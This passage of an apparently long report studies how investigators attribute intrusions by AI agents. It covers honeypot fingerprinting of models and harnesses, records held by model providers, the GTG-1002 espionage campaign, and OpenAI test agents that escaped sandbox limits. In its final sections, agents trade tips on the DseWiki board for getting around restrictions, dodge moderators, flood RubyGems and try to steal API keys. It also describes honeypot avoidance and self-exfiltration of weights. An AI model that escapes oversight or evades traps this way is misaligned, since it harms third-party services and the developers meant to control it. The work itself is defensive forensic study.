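the model m with the largest cos(f − μ, T(m) − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists deviate from the average in the same pattern, and 0 when their patterns are unrelated. More complex methods did no better on known models and did worse on new ones. A defender can add a model by storing a few of its runs, without retraining anything.

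The harness has little influence on what the model writes, so identifying it takes other methods. Harnesses differ in how they handle a command's output. Some hide anything that looks like a password before the model sees it, and each has its own rules about what to hide. Another trap, disguised as a system for updating a fleet of computers, leaks three credentials of different kinds in a log. The four harnesses in the test passed them on to the model as follows:

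| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If an agent later logs in with the complete three-part token, its harness is probably OpenCode or Claude Code. To narrow this down, the trap waits 150 seconds before answering one request and records what the caller does in the meantime, because each harness has its own time limit. It also records whether several checks arrive together or one after another. The defender keeps only the harnesses that fit every observation.

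### How often the traps were right

The researchers ran 15 models in three widely used harnesses, with Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, and had them attack the traps. In each run, the model had one of seven goals, such as gaining access or collecting data, worded in one of five ways. A random guess among the 15 models would be right about 7% of the time.

| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Both |
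|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk for messages between agents | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not used | Not used |

Most of the headline accuracy of about 90% therefore comes from agents that gave their own names. Identifying the model from writing alone is far more accurate than chance but would give an investigator the wrong answer about half the time, although the right model was among the top three candidates in 67% and 78% of runs. The combined figures hardly changed when the classifier had never seen the agent's harness or the type of goal. They varied more between models, from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok-4.6.

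The trap for harnesses identified the correct one in 92% of runs. Clear-cut observations settled 44% of runs, all correctly. In another 47%, the identification was correct but relied on weaker evidence, which a model can sometimes produce itself, for instance by setting its own time limit. Three of the six misses were sessions of only four to six requests. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its 96% identification rate may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

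What happens when someone wants to hide the model? The researchers told six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name. The agents gave it in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and so did the combined method, which trusts any valid name. Accuracy based on writing barely moved, from 81% to 77%. (Both are higher than the 54% in the table, but this test covered six models and a single goal that the classifier had already seen.)

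Pasquini and colleagues propose trusting a declared name only if the defender holds a template for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy against the disguised agents from 8% to 79%. The gain was this large partly because all three false names belonged to models outside the database. The agents were also instructed only to give a false name, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method would be if an agent changed its writing as well.

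Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) seems to do much better without any declared names. It identifies the model family from the shell commands that an agent enters on a honeypot, and was right in 98% of sessions. According to Pasquini and colleagues, though, it was tested on only seven models, each from a different family, and they all attacked a single scenario with the same goal. The test sessions were of the same kind as the training sessions. This is an easier problem than telling apart 15 models, some of them close relatives, across several goals and harnesses, so the two results are weak evidence of which method is better. One practical advantage of Trace is that intruders also enter shell commands on real servers.

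Other high scores come from settings that give the defender information or access that a victim would not have. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies which of 14 models is behind a browsing agent from the agent's actions and their timing, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 96%. But it assumes that the website's operator already knows the visitor is an agent. *AgentTrace* (2026) reaches over 94%, even when the agent's instructions deny its identity. It gives the agent awkward strings to copy and observes how it repairs the resulting errors, so the defender must be able to instruct the agent.

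### Models that are not on the list

As with the code classifiers, accuracy falls when the real model may be missing from the list. Lasso Security reports that LLMmap, an earlier method that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, was about 95% accurate when the model was certain to be on the list and 81% when it might not be. These figures are for direct access to the models, without a harness in between, so an investigator with only a victim's logs should expect a larger drop in accuracy.

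Until someone adds a new model to the writing classifier in *Say Shibboleth*, the classifier will assign that model's runs to whichever template is closest. Declared names don't depend on a list in the same way. In a small deployment on the internet, one trap recorded an agent that declared itself to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the study, so the method can find something its designers had not prepared for. But in a real attack nobody confirms the agent's identity afterwards, and agents give false names often enough that one declaration is not proof.

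The study tested 15 models as their makers released them, not fine-tuned copies, whose weights someone has adjusted with further training. Such a copy might keep the style of the original or come to resemble another model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that small differences can be detectable, since its method told two sizes of the same model apart 95% of the time. That method used whole conversations, however, and a victim usually has only a few commands and perhaps a note.

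The gap is widest for models that a developer has not yet released. Outsiders cannot collect sample runs from them, so they cannot build a template. If such a model escaped from a test, its developer would be best placed to recognise it, but might have reasons not to say so. Outsiders would also have no template for a misaligned AI that had been retrained in private, and there might be no developer who knew the current version.

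### Agents that avoid traps and victims that set none

An agent that avoids honeypots leaves no traces in them. Many honeypots are easy to spot because their owners never change the default settings. Bridges and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 19,000 on the internet using only 20 simple signatures. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), which Pasquini and colleagues summarise, tested whether an agent could recognise honeypots. The agent correctly identified open-source ones in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it didn't. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues built agents that skip suspicious machines to save their budget for genuine ones.

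The difference between 19% and 97% suggests that agents had the ability but did not use it unprompted. An agent that recognises one trap can still fall for another. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, against web applications with planted false secrets. Its instructions were to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but it still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those 30, its report also correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

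Defenders can also make their decoys more convincing. Pasquini and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to design and revise their traps, and interviewed the attacking agents afterwards about what had made them suspicious. The researchers expect any particular trap to become less useful once it is public, and see automatic redesign as the way to keep up. In 20 runs of one comparison, the agent had read the word "trap" in the name of the laboratory's own machine.

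A more basic limit is that most victims run no traps. If a shipping company discovers a March intrusion in June, it cannot go back and ask the agent to write an operator's log entry. It has only what its servers recorded, which may include shell commands and web requests but rarely several paragraphs of prose.

A campaign with many targets might still run into a trap somewhere. Suppose that one target in a hundred contains one and that an agent attacks 200 targets chosen at random. The chance that it meets at least one trap is

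1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the agent recognises and avoids 19% of traps, the chance falls only to 80%, but if it avoids 97%, the chance falls to about 6%. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and a careful attacker does not choose targets at random, but the calculation shows why avoidance matters much more for some agents than for others. The odds also favour the defender when an AI needs to break into many systems, and the attacker when it needs only one.

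A detection in one network helps the other victims only if investigators can show that the attacks were all part of the same campaign. To show this, they need older kinds of evidence, such as shared servers or reused files.

### From a model to a suspect

Investigators who correctly identify both the model and the harness may still learn little about who is responsible. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and Roh and colleagues note that by late August both financially motivated criminals and espionage groups were using it in real intrusions. Roh's team ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also on the panel in *Say Shibboleth*. An investigator who found this combination on a victim's network would know which model and harness had carried out the attack, but the people behind it could still be criminals, spies or researchers.

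The likelihood ratios from the previous section can be used to measure how much identifying the model helps attribution. Suppose that group A uses a certain model in 60% of its campaigns and that other attackers use it in 30% of theirs. If investigators could identify the model without error, finding it would double the odds that A was responsible. If they are right 90% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over 14 other models, the likelihood ratio falls only from 2 to 1.97. Better fingerprinting would therefore hardly help, because too many other attackers use the model for it to point strongly to A.

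Accuracy matters a great deal when the model is rare. If only 1% of other attackers use it, a perfect identification multiplies the odds by 60. The same 10% error rate reduces that factor to about 34, because many of the apparent identifications among other attackers would be mistakes.

An AI operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it what to do and how, may be more distinctive than its model, because two attackers using the same model will usually write different prompts. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* tests a method for recognising when two sets of conversations come from the same prompt. Given one conversation from each side, the method ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair about 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With 50 conversations per target, this rose to 94%. The data were synthetic, and an intrusion may provide no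 conversations. But a match would link two attacks to the same instructions, which is closer to what investigators need than a match to a model. It would not identify the person who wrote the instructions, and attackers can copy prompts as they copy malware.

Identifying the model is most useful for deciding where to look next. If the model is available only through its developer's service, some company processed the agent's requests and may have kept a record of the account. If it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, there may be no such company. A fingerprint points to a single organisation only if nobody else has the model, as when a developer is testing an unreleased model and no one has stolen a copy.

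## Records held by model providers, hosts and operators

An AI agent has to run on somebody's hardware. The model is usually so large that it needs a data centre, while the harness can run on almost any computer. If an attacker rents a small server, installs a harness on it and connects it to a commercial model, the victim's logs show only a connection from the rented server. But the hosting company knows which account is paying for the server, and the model provider has received the text that led to each command.

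| Who holds records | What they can show | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies, their times, the account and its network address | The account may be stolen, and the provider may keep no text for some customers |
| Cloud host | The customer, the rental period, and the machine's connections | The host rarely knows what the software was doing |
| Payment service | Who paid for the account or server | The card may be stolen |
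| Operator's own machine | Session logs, instructions, settings and lists of targets | Investigators have to get hold of the machine |

Agents also leave records with other services they use. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used. The agent had also left working material in two public repositories. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports in *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* that it retrieved 510 of the 547 items there.

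A victim usually needs the holder's cooperation or a court order to see these records, whereas a provider can search its own immediately. If the victim supplies its server names and the intruder's commands with their times, the provider can look for requests that contain those names and for replies that contain the same commands, sent a few seconds before the intruder ran them. A match would be much stronger evidence than response times or writing style, because it would come from the model's output. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents in July 2026 showed that someone still has to think of searching.

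### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

The Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025 is the best-known case of a model provider finding attackers in its own records. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, and banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and counted about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and notified the affected organisations, so its records evidently identified victims as well as attackers.

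Anthropic had some of these records before it understood what they showed. The attackers' framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so each request looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

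People chose the targets and approved the step from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to move further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes.

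Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. It bases this on the pace of the operations, which peaked at several per second, and on the fact that much more data went into the model than came out as text. This imbalance suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files, not writing explanations for a human reader.

These observations are good evidence that software did much of the work, but they don't show what percentage. In the two examples, human review takes only about 3% to 5% of the time if short reviews go with short tasks. The estimated human share of 10% to 20% must therefore include other work or use a different way of counting, which Anthropic does not explain. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubts the 90% figure.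 She points out that Claude invented credentials and that people had to correct such errors, and she thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient.

The figure also leaves out most of the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people first had to build the framework, which was the hardest part. People also kept returning to give instructions, which matters more for attribution than the exact share because each return added to the evidence about them.

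### The evidence for a Chinese sponsor

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company's full report repeats this conclusion without giving the evidence, but Klein described some of the evidence to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Usage logs showed that the group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

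Most of this is traditional evidence, but the working hours are surprising because an agent can run all night. The agent's dependence on people may explain them. If Claude had to wait for someone to approve the next step, its own activity would also have tended to follow office hours. A provider can also see when people type instructions, which a victim cannot. Office hours are always weak evidence of a country, though, and one quiet holiday may be a coincidence. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, depending on what overlapped.

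Outsiders cannot check this, and several critics complained about it. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of attacking computers and details of the tools used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these to find out whether the same campaign has hit them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report contained none. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that it also lacked any "attribution hint".

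Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Those partners can use the indicators to defend themselves, and some may be able to test the attribution, but everyone else has to take Anthropic's word for it. Even published indicators might not have shown who sponsored the group, because it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that many attackers use. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, uses the more cautious wording "likely China nexus".

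Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt, telling CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could build something in-house, so its choice of a closely monitored American model suggested that it wanted people to notice. That inference looks weaker a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European governments by a group that also used Claude, but tried hard to hide its malware from security products. In line with public reporting, Anthropic connects the group with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. Some state groups seem to accept the risk that a provider will catch them in order to use a more capable model.

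### The workspace that Unit 42 found

In the campaign that Unit 42 described on 30 July 2026, the decisive records came from the attacker's own machine. In response to a command sent through the messaging service Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 found settings, access keys, attack scripts, target lists, a history of typed commands and the agent's session logs.

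The settings and logs showed that the model was DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent, so nobody had to infer either from the agent's behaviour. They also recorded how the agent chose its targets. In a session on 7 May 2026, it first tried a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and that target's configuration blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten product families and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. From 25,209 exposed systems in China, it sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. This attack also failed, because it required a form open to anyone and the forms the agent found required a login.

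Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The logs suggest that the agent may have worked alone for the whole session, but the absence of messages is weaker evidence than a complete record would be. Other data was missing from the workspace, including a list of targets that the attacker had deleted.

The same person also carried out attacks by hand, and only these worked. The person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers of another kind. An investigator called in by one of those victims would have found an ordinary human intruder and might never have learned about the agent.

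Knowing which model was used did little to identify the person behind the campaign. Unit 42 traced two aliases to activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, including an automated service that collected news of software flaws. It concluded that a Chinese-speaking security researcher in Zhuhai ran the campaign. It described the researcher as an opportunist and named no sponsor.

Unit 42 recovered no conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, because the attacker had limited their storage on the server. Requests to Codex and Claude Code also passed through an intermediary. These precautions did not remove OpenAI's own records, and OpenAI had flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI could see only what reached its own models, while the workspace contained traces of at least four AI tools.

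Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini all leave logs of prompts on the computers where they run, and the company's researchers have collected many of these logs. In one case they recovered no conversation but found the attacker's standing instructions for the AI, which contained working notes in French and mentioned that the user dictated in French. A victim who saw only the agent's commands might have learned nothing about the attacker's language.

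### Stolen accounts and hijacked machines

A provider's records lead to an account, which may belong to someone other than the attacker. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic points out that a stolen key provides free computing and helps conceal the attacker, because the activity appears under the key owner's name.

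A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen AI keys for a month in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. The attacker rotated the keys and mixed the requests with those of the rightful owners. In another case, people suspected of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An investigator who relied only on the name on the account would have blamed the victim of an earlier theft. The requests still showed what the attackers wanted and often what language they worked in.

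Resellers add another layer between the provider and the user. Anthropic describes networks that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in countries it does not serve. It accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of sending requests through one network of 5,380 accounts. These accounts served mainly to copy Claude's abilities rather than to attack anyone, but criminals buy access from similar sellers.

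Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. If this is true, a person who believed they were using a Chinese model may have left records with an American company. Anthropic would know what the user had written and which account had relayed it, but not which of the Chinese company's customers had sent it. Anthropic judged from the content of one such request that the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese army.

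The provider may also lack the text of requests, because some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store that text. Anthropic found that a platform for life scientists in unsupported countries had used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking.

Attackers who run an agent on a hijacked computer risk being discovered by its owner. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a man who copied Claude Code and Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to researchers at the security firm OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts and the models' reasoning text. He had asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home internet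 address while asking about a possible break-in on one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

The attacker's copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer. If it still used that developer's account, Anthropic's records would have pointed to the developer instead of the attacker. The evidence that corrected the mistake came from the owner of a hacked server.

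### Open-weight models on private machines

If someone runs an open-weight model on hardware they control, no provider receives the requests, so there is no account to ban and no usage log to search for a victim's name. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002's suspicious pattern of requests while the attack was under way, but nobody outside the operation can do that when the attacker runs the model privately. People can also use open-weight models through a provider. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the attacker in Zhuhai used the company's own service, so DeepSeek probably held records of those requests. An American investigator might have had difficulty obtaining them from a company in China.

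Investigators still have the addresses the attack came from and anything decoys record. The harness also writes its logs on some machine, where they may stay until somebody deletes them.

The hardware also leaves a trail. The most capable open-weight models need expensive processors, which someone has to buy, rent or hijack. A seller or host can identify the customer, but many customers have innocent reasons for heavy computing, and a record of it does not show what it was for. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice the load or a higher bill. Hardware records can support an existing suspicion about a group, but they are much less useful for finding a suspect.

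Safeguards can also push attackers towards models that leave fewer records. Cisco Talos watched one person abandon a model that refused a request and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. If that version runs on the attacker's own machine, the refusal has made investigators' work harder. Refusing may still be worthwhile if the uncensored model is less capable. Refusals can also alert a provider, as happened with the OpenAI account in the Unit 42 case.

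If a misaligned AI copied its own weights to outside machines, its developer would have no record of what the copy did, much as with an open-weight model. This would be true even if the AI's weights had never been public, though the developer's own network might still contain traces of the copying.

### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Several proposals would create records that are now missing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes activity logs, real-time monitoring and identifiers that would tell people and services when they are dealing with an AI agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the shared technical systems this would require, including ways to connect an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party.

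Identifiers are useful when a developer that has nothing to hide loses control of a test. If OpenAI's agents had carried one in July 2026, Hugging Face would have known at once whom to contact. Something the agent does not control, such as the gateway between the test environment and the internet, has to attach the identifier. But an agent that escapes by a route the developer did not foresee may also bypass that gateway.

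Criminals and spies would have no reason to keep an identifier. The attacker in the Unit 42 case switched off an attribution setting in Claude Code. If nearly all legitimate agents carried identifiers, services could more easily tell them apart from other agents and treat those without one as suspicious. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password can pass for an employee, so nothing would prompt the victim's computer to check for an agent identifier.

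Identity checks on customers depend on companies, not on the agent. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts physical government-issued identity documents but not scans or photocopies. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that users must take a live selfie and that the policy covers the consumer plans. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report says the company's systems can demand verification when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that the company bans accounts that fail.

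Such a check makes it riskier to open an account in one's own name, but determined attackers can get around it. Anthropic describes a criminal group that used automation to pass identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. The group also tricked people into completing genuine checks and took over the verified sessions. These checks belonged to other companies but relied on similar documents and procedures. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists in May 2026, the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities.

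A model provider's identity checks do not cover people who run open-weight models elsewhere. Cloud hosts could check those who rent machines to run them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would not bind hosts in other countries, and a front company with genuine papers could satisfy it.

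| Who or what is behind the intrusion | Agent identifier | Provider's identity check | Cloud host's customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent that exceeds its task | Useful if the agent cannot remove it | Adds little, since the developer runs the model | Adds little beyond the developer's existing account |
| A person with their own account for a commercial model | Easy to remove | Useful | Useful if they also rent a server |
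| A person with a stolen key | Easy to remove | May identify the key's owner instead | Useful if they also rent a server |
| A person running an open-weight model on rented machines | Easy to remove | No effect | Useful unless the identity is false |
| A person or a misaligned AI using hijacked machines | Probably absent | No effect if the model runs there too | May identify the machine's owner instead |

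Even after investigators correctly identify a customer, they still have to connect that customer with the intrusion. A host may know who rented a machine without knowing what ran on it. A model provider that does not retain a customer's prompts and outputs may have a copy of the customer's passport and still be unable to tell whether that customer's agent sent the commands.

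## How OpenAI's agents were identified behind three incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing flooded a software registry with malicious packages, turned a German wiki into a message board and broke into Hugging Face. In each case, the agents had found ways around the limits on their internet access while looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's systems held records of this activity, but the public didn't learn whose agents they were until between about a week and four months later.

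### GemStuffer, a campaign without a purpose

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download packages for the language Ruby. According to *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), a report by a group of AI safety researchers called the Nightingale Collective, the agents uploaded their first package on 5 May. On 11 and 12 May they submitted more than 2,000. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed over 500 packages. After registration reopened, the agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

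Security companies noticed the flood of packages almost immediately. According to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, the company's software flagged more than 120 packages on 11 May. Mend puts the total after a day at tens of thousands, far above Nightingale's figure, so the two counts probably cover different things.

The security company Socket named the campaign GemStuffer. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Socket's analyst Edwards (2026) tracked 155 packages and versions. Their scripts downloaded meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, packed the pages into new gems and uploaded those to RubyGems. Most of this material was already public. Edwards suggested that the campaign might be spam, a trial version of a self-spreading program, an automated scraper that used RubyGems as free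 storage, or a deliberate test of how far a registry could be abused. He also thought the attacker might be using the council websites to show that they could attack government systems. A Dark Reading article reposted by Blizine (2026) called the primary victim unclear and raised the question of what the attacker might be planning next.

Edwards' "automated scraper" came close to the truth, but he did not consider an AI agent, and he read several details of the code as signs of a skilled person. He took a file-writing command that avoided errors with unusual characters as evidence of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". Another command set the file permissions that Ruby's tools require, which suggested to him that the author had tried the technique before. The three API keys looked to him like a precaution in case RubyGems revoked one.

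These inferences were reasonable for a human attacker, but a language model trained on large amounts of Ruby code can get such details right without years of practice. Several agents working separately might also each have obtained a key without any plan. Edwards also assumed that someone had planted the scripts on victims' computers and advised readers to search for them there. Kitts and colleagues later found that agents had run code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for new gems.

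Others described the attacker in the usual terms. Mend referred to "attacker-controlled accounts", and OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors" with bot accounts. Neither phrase rules out an AI operator. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio*, written after the discovery, states that the people handling the case had assumed the attackers were human, and Edwards' analysis fits that description.

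### The message board on a German wiki

The trail to OpenAI began on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. After the Hugging Face break-in, the three Nightingale authors and Cormac Slade Byrd, another researcher, searched the web for further traces of AI agents. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they looked for old websites that accept changes through ordinary page requests, because an agent that was only supposed to read the web might still be able to write there. They asked the language model Kimi K3 for examples, and one of its suggestions was UseModWiki, a program for running wikis. DseWiki ran on this kind of software.

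The Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter write in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed research tasks, and they left one another answers and tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. According to TechSpot, one agent left such a tip and another reported using it successfully 14 minutes later.

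A moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ".

The researchers concluded that the users were AI agents because the users worked at superhuman speed, focused on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests, and called one another agents. This evidence seems convincing, since few people would have reason to stage thousands of such exchanges on a site that hardly anyone read.

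The evidence pointing to OpenAI was weaker. About half the agents used names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. TechSpot adds that the logs contained page requests from ChatGPT, which any user can cause by asking it to open a link.

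The logs also showed repeated visits from internet addresses that belong to OpenAI. These are much harder to fake, because the visitor has to be on the company's network. The visits came after the main activity and before the researchers published anything, so somebody at OpenAI evidently had a reason to look at an obscure German wiki. The visits suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts, but they do not show that its agents wrote them, since an employee might have been just as interested in an impostor using the company's name.

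Together, this evidence made OpenAI the most likely source. According to Ars Technica, the researchers still had to make an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it.

### From the wiki to RubyGems

OpenAI's confirmation gave investigators a large public sample of behaviour that certainly came from its agents, which they had previously lacked. Nightingale published the data with its report of 4 September, so others could search for the same tricks and topics elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who joined the search, including Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, who started within hours.

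By 9 September, researchers had found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and the university's public statistics page displayed those requests, including someone's key for an FBI crime database.

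Wiedermann-Möller was also the first to discover that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues followed this up and published their case against OpenAI on 11 September. They worked only from the packages, which were public, without access to the agents' reasoning. Their evidence varies considerably in strength.

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They treat this as evidence of a swarm of agents, but not of OpenAI's involvement. The result seems to be weak evidence even of a swarm, because such detectors are unreliable on code and a person could have uploaded packages written by a chatbot.

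The names are more specific. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openaixyz". A forger could have typed all of this in seconds, and Pasquini and colleagues found with their traps that agents misstate their identity quite often. But nobody outside OpenAI was looking for its stray agents in May, and someone framing the company would probably have left a clearer sign than three letters inside a random string. The names are therefore some evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but not enough to accuse the company.

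They had also been public for months without helping anyone identify the attacker. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package "oaicx2721076" as malicious on 7 July, two months before Nightingale connected the campaign with OpenAI.

The most important evidence was the overlap between the RubyGems case and the wiki. Infosecurity Magazine reports Nightingale's finding that agents in both had accessed 49 of the same files. Also, 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a service the wiki agents had used heavily to convert web pages into plain text. Many packages mentioned example.com, an address the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post.

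Of these, example.com is very weak evidence, because it exists for use in examples and programmers everywhere test with it. The text service is somewhat more distinctive, though many unrelated AI tools use it. The 49 files are much stronger evidence, because two unconnected attackers would be unlikely to need so many of the same obscure documents.

But Nightingale adds that the agents in May were looking for different files, mostly from British councils. The shared files presumably come from later packages, perhaps the 83 that the agents uploaded on 18 June, when activity on the wiki was near its peak. If so, the link between the May flood and the wiki depends on the methods, the names and the similarity between the May and June packages.

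The programmer Simon Willison wrote a blog post with the same title as the report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). He finds the similar files and methods the most convincing part of the case, given what OpenAI had already confirmed about the wiki. The order of events supports him. The flood of packages on 11 and 12 May came before the first posts on DseWiki, so whoever uploaded the packages cannot have copied the methods from there.

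This evidence could connect the two incidents, but it couldn't connect either to OpenAI, because the overlap would have looked the same if an impostor had been behind both. The shared method was evidence against the company only because the wiki agents' identity was confirmed.

OpenAI then confirmed the RubyGems case as well, saying that its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. This explains why the campaign had puzzled analysts, who had looked for somebody who would gain from collecting council agendas. The agents were probably just answering research questions, and RubyGems gave them a roundabout route to the pages. Willison points to a code comment in which one agent described the program as a "malicious crawler". An analyst could easily have mistaken the comment for a criminal's note.

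OpenAI's quoted statement does not mention the most serious allegation. According to Nightingale, agents tried on 12 May to steal other users' API keys through a flaw that came to light only in July. TechRadar's *RubyGems accuse des agents d’OpenAI d’avoir lancé une attaque massive* reports that RubyGems has found no evidence that they succeeded but cannot completely rule it out.

Nightingale understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them its agents were responsible. Willison saw two possible explanations, both bad: OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs, or found it and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that OpenAI employees had learned of their agents' role only from Nightingale's discovery. If these unnamed sources are right, OpenAI needed outsiders to point out the attack even though it had the best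 records of it.

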